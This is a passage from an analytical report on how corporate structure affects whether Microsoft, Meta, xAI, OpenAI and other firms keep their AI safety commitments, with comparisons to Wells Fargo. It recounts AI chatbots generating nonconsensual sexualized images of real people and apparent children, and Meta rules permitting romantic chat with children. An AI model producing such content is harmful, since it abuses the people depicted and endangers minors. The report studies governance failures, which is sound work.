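The code would still not cover all the models Copilot uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic train some of them under their own rules. Copilot's managers don't answer directly to Microsoft AI, so that division may have little power to make them use only models that follow the code. Training a model to accept shutdown also doesn't require a product team to build a control for shutting it down.

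Nadella addressed that problem in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he argued that an advanced model resembles a powerful employee who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, so an authorized person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

This is good advice, and Nadella is one of the few people who could make every Microsoft division follow it. But to turn his public argument into an internal rule, Microsoft would have to make the control a launch requirement and refuse to release products without it. The requirement would have to specify who counts as authorized, such as a customer's administrator or a Microsoft engineer, and how quickly the control must work. Microsoft has shown it can attach consequences to this kind of priority, since it tied part of its senior executives' pay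 to security after 2023.

A stop control would also not fix the weakness in the India case. It lets someone interrupt a model that is already running, whereas the Deployment Safety Board was supposed to decide whether the model should reach users. Microsoft could presumably have switched Sydney off at any time in November 2022, but nobody with the authority to act seems to have read Gupta's complaint on the company's website.

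## Who decides on product safety at Meta and at xAI within SpaceX?

The founders have most of the power over product safety at both companies, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI, SpaceX's AI business. A federal regulator has limited Zuckerberg's control over privacy decisions, but Meta's central staff still approved chatbot rules that allowed romantic conversations with children. xAI had few safety staff, and they had little power. People inside the company say Musk pressed for fewer restrictions shortly before users of its Grok chatbot flooded a social network with sexualized images of real people.

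### A review Meta can't abolish

Google and Microsoft designed their own AI reviews and can change them, but Meta has to run a privacy review because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered it to. The FTC's first order, in 2012, barred the company, then called Facebook, from misrepresenting how it shared people's data and required it to have a reasonable privacy programme.

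According to the FTC (2019), Facebook broke that order within months. It removed a notice from its main privacy page warning users that apps their friends used could see their information, and it kept sharing the information. Facebook promised to stop in 2014, but the FTC alleged that it continued until at least June 2018. The FTC also alleged that Facebook often enforced its rules on app developers according to whether it made money from them. The economic theories would predict this, since the company could easily measure the revenue and users bore the loss of privacy.

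Facebook settled in 2019 for $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year and almost 20 times the largest earlier penalty for a privacy or data security violation. The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. It came with a new order, lasting 20 years, that changed who makes decisions inside the company:

- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, which ended what the FTC called Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over it.
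- Compliance officers run the privacy programme, and only that committee can remove them.
- Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must separately certify every quarter that the company is following the programme. A false certification exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties.
- An outside assessor does its own sampling and testing, and reports to the committee every quarter. The FTC can remove the assessor.
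- Facebook must review the privacy effects of every new or modified product before launch, including at Instagram and WhatsApp.

On paper, this is the most coherent commitment examined so far. It applies in every division, an outsider checks it, and it gives the people doing the checking the independence that NASA's safety staff lacked. It is less clear who can stop a launch, because the FTC describes a required review and a written record of the decision but doesn't mention a veto for the compliance officers.

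### Automating the reviewers

Meta's reviewers also considered risks outside the FTC's order, such as harm to minors and the spread of misinformation. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports, based on internal documents, that people did almost all of this work until 2025, when Meta began to automate up to 90% of it.

Risk assessors previously had to approve an update before it could reach Meta's billions of users. Now the product team fills in a questionnaire, and in most cases an AI system gives an "instant decision" that lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself verifies that it has met them before launching. A person reviews some projects, such as those that involve a new kind of risk or those where the team wants more advice, but the product team decides whether to request this review.

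A team that wants a chatbot to remember what teenagers tell it might describe the feature as personalization. The system may then list requirements for storing data without identifying the possibility that a lonely 14-year-old will become attached to the chatbot. A human reviewer might miss this too, but could ask questions that aren't on the form.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta does judge product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger had seen earlier self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people rewarded for a measured task tend to neglect an unmeasured one. Meta's old system partly protected against this by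 having people outside the product team assess risks, but the new one returns much of that work to the team.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents, however, showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, youth risk and violent content. Both may be true, because a small change to a feature for teenagers can be low-risk. In that case, the important decision is whether a project counts as low-risk, and the team that wants to launch it seems to have a large part in deciding that.

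The case for some automation is reasonable. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, pointed out that people can only do so much in the time they have, though she thought the systems would need human checks. With an automated questionnaire, every division also answers the same questions, while human reviewers may vary. Meta could therefore review more products but block fewer of them.

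European users may have kept more protection. Meta told its staff that decisions on products and data in the European Union would stay with its headquarters in Ireland, where laws such as the Digital Services Act require closer policing of online platforms. The same feature could launch in the United States after an instant decision but face more oversight in Europe.

Meta's auditors are in a position to know how often the automated reviews made wrong decisions, and whether the mistakes were concentrated in areas such as youth safety. Outsiders would need those figures to judge Meta's assurance that only low-risk decisions were affected. The FTC's description of its order doesn't specify that a person must carry out the required reviews, so meeting that requirement is poor evidence that the automated ones work.

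### The chatbot rules that headquarters approved

In August 2025 Reuters disclosed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to The Decoder, the examples included describing an eight-year-old as a "work of art".

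Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to the Reuters article carried by Global News. These central functions had approved a single set of rules for three large apps, as a coherent commitment should have.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said such content was inconsistent with Meta's policies and should never have been allowed. Senator Ed Markey noted in a letter to Meta that the company had called the rule an error.

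*Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* reports that the rules barred a chatbot from describing a child under 13 in terms suggesting that the child was sexually desirable. Whoever wrote that had thought about children and sex and decided where the limit should be, which makes it harder to believe that the permission was included by accident. An error is still possible, since busy executives can easily miss a paragraph in a document that long.

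The same article cites a Reuters report that Zuckerberg told his team to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious versions seemed "boring". Meta didn't comment on his part in the rules, and nothing public shows that he read the passage about children. But if the report is right, the people approving the rules knew what the chief executive wanted. The FTC's order protects Meta's privacy officers from him, but a chatbot can flirt with a child without mishandling any data, and the order doesn't protect an ethicist who reviews what a chatbot may say.

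Within weeks of the disclosure, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. TechBriefly (2025) reported that by late September new guidelines also forbade chatbots to describe or discuss minors in a sexualized way. Markey had warned Meta in 2023 about the risks chatbots pose to minors, so the company had time to make these changes earlier. It evidently had the power too, since it could rewrite the rules for all three apps within weeks.

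The document records what Meta allowed but not how often its chatbots spoke to children this way. It is still strong evidence that the value of central approval depends on the judgment of the people who give it.

### Grok's images on X

xAI acquired the social network X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public. Musk controlled all three companies throughout. The worst of the Grok episode came just before the second deal, when xAI owned both the model and the network where the model's images spread.

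| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | xAI builds Grok's image editing into X, and three senior safety employees announce that they are leaving |
| Late December | Users begin asking Grok, in public posts, to undress people in photographs |
| January 3, 2026 | Musk warns that people who use Grok to make illegal content will face consequences |
| By January 9 | xAI limits image generation to paying subscribers |
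| January 14 | xAI announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing on X |
| February 2 | SpaceX acquires xAI |
| February 3 | Reuters reports that Grok still makes such images in response to private requests |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days ending January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. Even if either estimate is far too high, the amount of abuse would still be very large.

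xAI already had a rule against this. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic likenesses of people and the sexualization of children, according to Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. But a policy like this mainly binds users. It doesn't require an engineer to build a filter, or give anyone the right to delay a feature that lacks one.

The company's safety framework didn't help either, since xAI could have followed it exactly and still released the image editor. A new version dated December 31, in the middle of the episode, concentrated on malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). The next version took effect on June 30 and names four main areas of severe risk, which don't include sexual images (xAI, 2026). It mentions "risk owners" and the possibility of shutting a system down, but doesn't identify who could order a shutdown.

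### Who could have stopped it?

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. But the staff found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact, and Gold's sources said they had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. X usually caught images of child abuse by matching them against a database of known ones, a method that wouldn't automatically catch a picture Grok had just made.

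xAI had its own AI safety team, which consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Its job was to prevent major harms such as help with cyberweapons. Other employees knew about the images, however. One person who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

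Musk was chief executive of the company that owned both Grok and X, so he had the authority to act. One of Gold's sources said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained about restrictions on the image generator at a meeting in the weeks before the episode. Another source said staff had raised concerns about Grok's inappropriate content directly with Musk. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that he promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

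Most of these accounts are anonymous, and some come from former employees who may resent how the company treated them. Musk said in January that he wasn't aware of Grok making any naked images of minors, that Grok refused illegal requests, and that the company immediately fixed any failure caused by "adversarial hacking." In November 2026 the company told Silverman that the people responsible had worked aggressively to get around its safeguards and that it had acted promptly to tighten them (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

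Many requests were plain public instructions to put a woman in a bikini, and Grok carried them out for weeks, though some users probably did look for ways around the safeguards. The first restriction left the tool open to anyone who paid, which critics told Nolan (2026) was "insulting". Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the second applied to everyone on X. Nine Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues. *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026) reported that Grok still made sexualized images when they asked privately, even after they had warned it that the subject didn't consent.

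Better safeguards existed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan images for children and make the AI more cautious when it detects a child. But this slows down answers, takes more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher between January 1 and 19 than in the same part of December, while the people in the pictures bore most of the immediate harm.

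The divide between X and xAI clearly made things worse. X's safety staff knew about abuse on the network and xAI's engineers controlled the model, but nine months after the merger the two groups still had no reliable way to work together, an example of what Weick called loose coupling. If this had been the main problem, though, a warning to Musk should have solved it. Gold's source says staff did warn him. If that is right, a clearer organizational chart probably wouldn't have been enough, although it might have got the filters for images of children working sooner.

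### What SpaceX's board oversees

In its June 2026 filing, SpaceX warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode could produce explicit, nonconsensual or exploitative images and lead to lawsuits. It also disclosed that regulators in several countries were investigating Grok and that it had already lost access to some markets. Securities law requires warnings like these, but a company can give them without changing the product.

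According to the filing, the board and its committees oversee major risks, and executives are directly responsible for managing them. SpaceX planned two committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. The audit committee oversees legal compliance, so it could consider illegal images, but neither committee had a specific duty to oversee AI safety. The board can create other committees.

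A safety committee would still answer to a board that Musk controls. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk is also chief executive and chairman, and only a majority of one class of shares can remove him from the board or as its chairman. He holds most of that class, so in practice nobody can remove him without his consent.

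Musk's pay gives him no particular reason to slow the launch of an AI product. One award of a billion shares depends on SpaceX reaching certain market values and founding a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Another depends on market value and on building enormous data centres away from Earth. Neither depends on the safety of AI products. The terms of these awards may not matter much, because Musk already owns so much of the company that he would care about its value anyway.

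In the rocket business, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally licenses launches one at a time. After several Starship test flights went wrong, SpaceX couldn't fly again until the FAA had decided that the problem didn't affect public safety. Musk has the same authority over rocket engineers as over Grok's developers, but the FAA can stop a launch, while nobody outside the company had to approve Grok's image editor before it reached X.

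Lawsuits can still make product decisions more expensive afterwards. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) reports that SpaceX set aside more than $350 million in August 2026 for probable litigation costs, though that figure also covers privacy and patent disputes. Oregon and Virginia sued the company in November. On December 1, New Mexico sued Musk personally as well, alleging that staff warnings had been ignored (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). A former xAI engineer has also sued, claiming he was fired for raising concerns about Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

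The courts haven't tested these claims. The New Mexico case is unusual because it seeks to hold Musk, who has the most authority over Grok, responsible for some of the harm, whereas a fine on SpaceX would cost him only indirectly.

### When the founder is the headquarters

Meta had far more central review than xAI. It had policy staff, lawyers, an ethicist and a federally supervised privacy programme, while xAI had a handful of safety employees and a framework that didn't identify who was in charge. Both companies nevertheless allowed sexualized content involving children, and in both cases insiders reported that the founder wanted a more engaging product. Weak control over divisions therefore can't fully explain broken safety commitments, because headquarters sometimes has enough control and uses it to work against them.

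Both cases count against Williamson's argument for a strong headquarters. The evidence is stronger for xAI because its staff reportedly warned Musk, whereas it isn't known whether Zuckerberg heard any warning about Meta's chatbot rules before Reuters asked about them.

Founder control doesn't have to make a company less safe. A founder who cared about a safety rule could impose it on every division faster than a committee could, and could accept a loss of revenue that a hired executive might be afraid to explain to shareholders. Meta and xAI both have dominant founders, but the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety ratings moved Meta up from sixth to fourth place and xAI down from fourth to seventh.

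Executives who are not dominant founders can also override reviewers, as Google's launch of Bard showed. But directors can replace a hired chief executive who keeps ignoring safety warnings, whereas SpaceX's directors would need Musk's vote to replace him.

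## Do large groups keep their commitments less well than single-business labs?

The available evidence doesn't show that large groups keep their commitments less well than single-business labs. OpenAI and Anthropic score higher than every large group in the two main outside ratings, but several smaller labs score far below Google and Meta. Interviews with people who work on AI suggest that start-ups find safety work harder to sustain than large companies do. Leading companies of both kinds have also weakened promises to pause development.

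### What employees tell researchers

Most research inside companies concerns "responsible AI", a broad term that covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, all drawing on people who build AI products. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies prioritize this work less than developing and releasing AI. The teams responsible for it are understaffed and must fit their tests into schedules set by model developers or product teams. Leaders frequently resist when employees ask for a test that would cost money or delay a launch.

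Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this neglect in companies of any size. Deng and colleagues cite six studies for the finding that start-ups have more trouble than large technology companies. People at small firms understood why they should test a model for bias, but their companies had to move fast to survive and lacked larger companies' dedicated teams. This supports the argument that a large group can spread the cost of specialists across many products. It applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are far larger and richer than most start-ups.

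Deng and colleagues also found improvement. In studies from before 2023, employees often discovered bias by accident or tested for it only after a public complaint. More recent studies describe regular testing, compulsory checklists and internal audits. In some companies, good documentation of a model's tests now counts toward an employee's performance targets, which directly addresses the problem of unmeasured duties. Employees still worry that the paperwork will become a formality. Review boards that include other departments or outsiders remain rare and often lack clear authority.

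These findings rest mostly on what people were willing to tell an interviewer. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. An experiment might give some product teams an independent reviewer and compare their launches with other teams'. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a company's structure caused the neglect.

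Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft benefits from a finding that large companies do better than start-ups. But most of the review is unflattering to large companies, so there is no obvious sign of bias. Most of the studies it covers examined older predictive systems rather than generative AI, which is a bigger limitation. The review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places researchers still need to study. Academic research has therefore hardly begun to compare a frontier lab with a product division of a large group.

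### Who decides on a product team?

Earlier researchers found that employees with ethical concerns had little power. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, described people working on responsible AI with poorly matched incentives and unclear roles. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that company ethicists spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources, and often had to argue that an ethical change would also make the product better. To these employees, product managers appeared to have the power to advance or block an ethical concern.

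Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries, about half of whom called themselves product managers. The managers mostly saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by people above them. They thought their superiors made the important ethical decisions.

At larger and more specialized companies, some managers assumed that another team had already dealt with the matter. One of them, whom the researchers call Peter, said there were so many teams and so much bureaucracy before a launch that he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tool. Smith and colleagues ask who ultimately decides if engineers look to product managers for a decision and product managers look to their own superiors.

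Size could weaken a safety promise even if nobody wants to break it. A central office for responsible AI gives product managers somewhere to send difficult cases, but it also gives them a reason to think somebody else is watching. At a small lab, a manager is more likely to know who is supposed to run a test and to hear if it hasn't been run.

In the survey, 47% of respondents had taken steps to protect private data, 25% had audited a generative AI tool and 14% had done red-teaming, the first item on the White House list. About 20% had used none of the eight practices the researchers asked about.

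The researchers then compared these answers with what the same people reported about their workplaces. When respondents reported that leaders were committed to responsible AI, their odds of having adopted a given practice were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high, depending on the practice. The range was 1.83 to 7.06 for companies with responsible AI principles and 2.20 to 14.44 for those with a policy on generative AI, with the highest figure for red-teaming.

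Readers who mistake odds for probabilities will overestimate the difference. Suppose 10% of teams without committed leaders do red-teaming, which makes the odds 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by four gives 4 to 9, or about 31% of teams, rather than 40%. The paper's phrase "up to fourteen times more likely" overstates the largest effect in the same way.

Still, the results suggest that what headquarters says matters to product teams, and that decoupling is seldom complete. They don't prove that a statement from the top changes anyone's behaviour, because respondents described both their employer and their own conduct, and conscientious employees may be more likely to notice a policy. Smith and colleagues also adjusted for company size, so these odds can't show whether large companies do better or worse than small ones. Google funded the study, and an unnamed large technology company in California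 circulated the invitation to interviewees.

The clearest lesson for headquarters is that clear incentives are associated with more resource-intensive safety work. Employees who reported such incentives were more likely to have done audits, bias tests and red-teaming, but not significantly more likely to have protected private data or documented a model. One person can decide to keep customer records out of a chatbot, but delaying a launch requires agreement from more senior people, in single-business labs as much as in large groups.

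### How the White House signatories scored

Outside raters have compared companies directly. The table shows Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments and the scores from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Kind | White House score, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lab | 83% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | Lab | 80% | 2.66 |
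| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | Group | 77% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | Group | 73% | not rated |
| Amazon | Group | 67% | not rated |
| Meta | Group | 67% | 1.32 |
| Cohere | Lab | 43% | not rated |
| Inflection | Lab | 37% | not rated |
| Stability AI | Lab | 37% | not rated |
| Z.ai | Lab | not a signatory | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Group | not a signatory | 0.87 |
| xAI | Group | not a signatory | 0.65 |
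| DeepSeek | Lab | not a signatory | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Lab | not a signatory | 0.33 |

Whether single-business labs or large groups score better on the White House commitments depends on which labs are counted. OpenAI and Anthropic average 82%, compared with 71% for the four groups. But including Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI, which scored much lower, brings the labs' average down to 56%.

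The table leaves out Apple, which came last with 13%. Apple is organized mainly by function rather than into divisions, and it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Counting it as a group would lower the groups' average to 59%, still slightly above the labs' average.

Scores differ much more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, than by company structure. The six members at the time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) averaged 74%, while the other ten signatories averaged 41%. Frontier developers attract more scrutiny and have the resources to publish more, whether or not they have other businesses.

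The scoring method also tends to favour large groups. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company with many divisions has more chances to earn each point, and contradictory conduct in another division doesn't remove it. The researchers observed that very large companies may act well in one part of the business while regressing in another.

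For promises about a particular model, the researchers examined only the company's flagship, so a division's product built on an older model or another developer's model wouldn't have affected the score. Labs benefited too, because a company with no audio or image models automatically got full marks for labelling such content. Without those four points, Cohere's score would fall from 43% to 35%.

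One of the 30 indicators is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams with resources or with authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, Google because it had made trust and safety assessments part of its preparations for launching a model. This is a rare measure on which a group beat both leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, though it relies on Google's own description. The reviewers who warned against launching Bard also had a place in the process, but that didn't let them stop the launch.

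### Nine companies in the AI Safety Index

For the summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. The four companies that belong to larger groups (Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI) average 1.21, and the five single-business labs average 1.32. The difference of 0.11 is about a third of the gap between a C and a C+.

Comparing each of the four groups with each of the five labs can reveal a consistent pattern that an average hides. Of the 20 pairs, the lab scores higher in ten and the group in the other ten.

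The labs' small lead in average score also depends on how xAI is classified, since it joined SpaceX only in February 2026. If xAI counts as a lab, the groups average 1.40 and the labs 1.21, so the order reverses. A company's home country seems to matter at least as much as its structure. OpenAI and Anthropic score well above Google DeepMind and Meta, but in China, Alibaba Cloud scores the same as Z.ai and higher than DeepSeek.

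xAI's rank fell between the editions of the index published before and after its deal with SpaceX. The fall is weak evidence of how joining SpaceX affected xAI's safety work, because the Grok episode began before the deal and Musk controlled the company throughout.

The Future of Life Institute also relied mostly on public documents, supplemented by a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may have given the experts more to reward. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it, and that poor disclosure is difficult to distinguish from poor practice.

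The raters' own views may also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. A strict panel might lower every grade without changing the comparison. Mistral objected more specifically that the index penalizes companies that let customers download and adapt their models. If Mistral is right, the labs' average is probably too low, because DeepSeek, the other lab near the bottom, also releases its models this way.

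The main problem for judging coherence is what the institute chose to grade. It rated Google DeepMind, Alibaba Cloud and xAI, each of which is only one part of a corporate group. Google DeepMind could have earned a perfect grade for its safety framework without the experts learning whether the teams behind Search or Chrome follow it. Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud units sell many other developers' models, weren't in the index. The institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard.

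The index's governance grades are the most relevant here because they cover a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four companies failed. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. That could give the two labs an advantage, because often only an employee can tell outsiders that a product team skipped a test.

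However, the experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had all handled dissent in ways that didn't match their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging it.

### Labs loosen their promises too

A pledge to pause is among the most demanding safety promises a company can make, because it may lose ground to rivals that carry on. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic and OpenAI are single-business labs, while the other two belong to large groups, so having a single business evidently didn't stop companies from backing away from the pledge.

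Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. It had committed to a unilateral pause, but version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits it only to consider one, depending on what competitors do. One of the institute's experts thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

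Companies have a serious reason to make their restraint depend on their competitors' restraint. If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may reach dangerous capabilities first, with fewer safeguards. But if every company sets this condition, they can all lower their standards together without breaking a written rule. These changes applied to the whole company, so they weakened the commitments without making them less coherent.

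The institute's experts also asked who could stop a release. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but its leaders can override it, and the institute recommended removing that power. It recommended that Google DeepMind clarify which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of its executives. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and has committed to outside reviews of whether it follows its own procedures, and the experts rated these arrangements more highly.

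### Mira Murati's testimony

Executives at a single-business lab work close to the people who build its products, which ought to make a safety rule easier to enforce but can also make it easier to get around. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave recorded testimony in *Musk v. Altman* about a new model that might have needed approval from the company's deployment safety board. She said under oath that Sam Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted the model from the board's review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

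Accounts differ on what happened next. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure the model went through the board anyway. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made what appears to be the same allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, but contended that Altman had released it without a safety review. An expert witness on nonprofit governance told the court that a board couldn't accept such conduct if Molo proved it.

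Murati's testimony is better evidence than an anonymous complaint about a company's culture, because she was speaking under oath about a specific statement made to her. However, she had reasons to be critical. She briefly replaced Altman as chief executive when the board removed him in 2023, and she accused him of "creating chaos" among executives, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Musk, who brought the lawsuit, owns a competitor.

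If her account is right, the problem was a chief executive misdescribing a rule to a senior colleague, not a distant division ignoring headquarters. If TokenFeed's version is also right, the rule was followed because she knew whom to ask and made the effort to check. A product manager several levels down in a large group might have found such a claim harder to check, or might have assumed, as Peter did, that someone else had already checked it.

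Labs also change as they grow. Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI employee who testified about the test in India, said the company was very research-focused when she joined in 2021 but over time became "more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. Campbell, a witness for Musk's side, still conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). As a lab adds products, each with its own managers and sales targets, it will have more of the problems of a multidivisional company.

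### OpenAI slows down a model

OpenAI's decision to pause parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is some evidence that a lab will accept a delay for safety. OpenAI had determined that the model might reach the "critical" level in its safety framework, and it added more safety testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as perhaps the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of cyber risks.

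The model reached that level. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on September 3 with stronger protections. It gave a limited set of organizations access first and reserved the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

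The nearest equivalent at a large group is Google's decision to hold back Imagen in 2022. Other groups may have delayed models without saying so, since a company with many products has less need to explain why one is late.

OpenAI's pause counts against the idea that only a group with profits from other businesses can afford to wait. But the pause may have cost OpenAI fairly little, because the company stopped only parts of the work and released the model less than a month after Axios reported the pause. OpenAI's leaders can also override its Safety Advisory Group, so the advisers probably couldn't have forced a delay without the leaders' agreement.

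## Why did firm-wide rules fail at Wells Fargo, BP and Boeing?

Firm-wide rules failed at Wells Fargo, BP and Boeing largely because the people supposed to uphold them depended on the businesses they were checking. Wells Fargo's chief risk officer could try to persuade the head of the branch network but couldn't give her orders. BP's headquarters relied on its refineries for figures that revealed little about the risk of an explosion. At Boeing, managers could influence the pay of employees who approved aircraft designs on the government's behalf.

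Official investigators examined all three companies, with access to staff and documents that researchers rarely get at AI companies. Their findings are better evidence than most of what is known about AI companies, though limits on each inquiry affected where investigators put the blame.

### False accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had a company-wide statement of values and dismissed employees who opened accounts without a customer's consent. But the Community Bank, the division that ran its branches, set sales goals that rose every year. People there called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked districts by sales, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs for missing a goal. Some opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, or moved money into new accounts so that the accounts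 would count as genuine sales.

Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees between January 2011 and March 2016 for breaking its sales rules. The bank's independent directors then investigated and published their findings in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). A law firm assisting them conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. In August 2017, Wells Fargo announced that a wider review, covering January 2009 to September 2016, had identified 3.5 million potentially unauthorized accounts, about 190,000 of which had incurred fees.

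Wells Fargo's directors put much of the blame on the bank's decentralized structure. Executives told division heads to "run it like you own it", and each division had its own risk and personnel staff. The Community Bank's risk officer reported directly to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and only secondarily to the central risk staff.

Wells Fargo's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could raise a problem with the chief executive or the board but couldn't order a division to change. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told him that the sales goals were unrealistic. Loughlin asked the Community Bank to explain its goals to a committee of senior managers, and found that the presentation had a lot of jargon and few figures. After he spoke at a meeting of Stevens's managers, Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, phoned Stevens and told her to stop talking to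 Loughlin and "toe the line". Loughlin called the instruction ridiculous, but he had no authority over Tolstedt.

Different people at the top of the bank learned the number of dismissals at different times, and reacted very differently.

| Date | Who | What they learned | How they reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2013 | Chief operational risk officer | About 1,000 dismissals a year | Considered the number low and stable |
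| November 2013 | Chief executive John Stumpf | The Community Bank had dismissed 1% of its staff | Took this as proof that nearly everyone behaved well |
| April 2014 | Loughlin | About 1,000 dismissals in 2013 | Was surprised and concerned |
| May 2015 | The board's risk committee | 230 dismissals, instead of the total it had requested | Members believe the presentation misinformed them |
| September 2016 | The whole board | About 5,300 dismissals in five years | Agreed to end sales goals and began the investigation |

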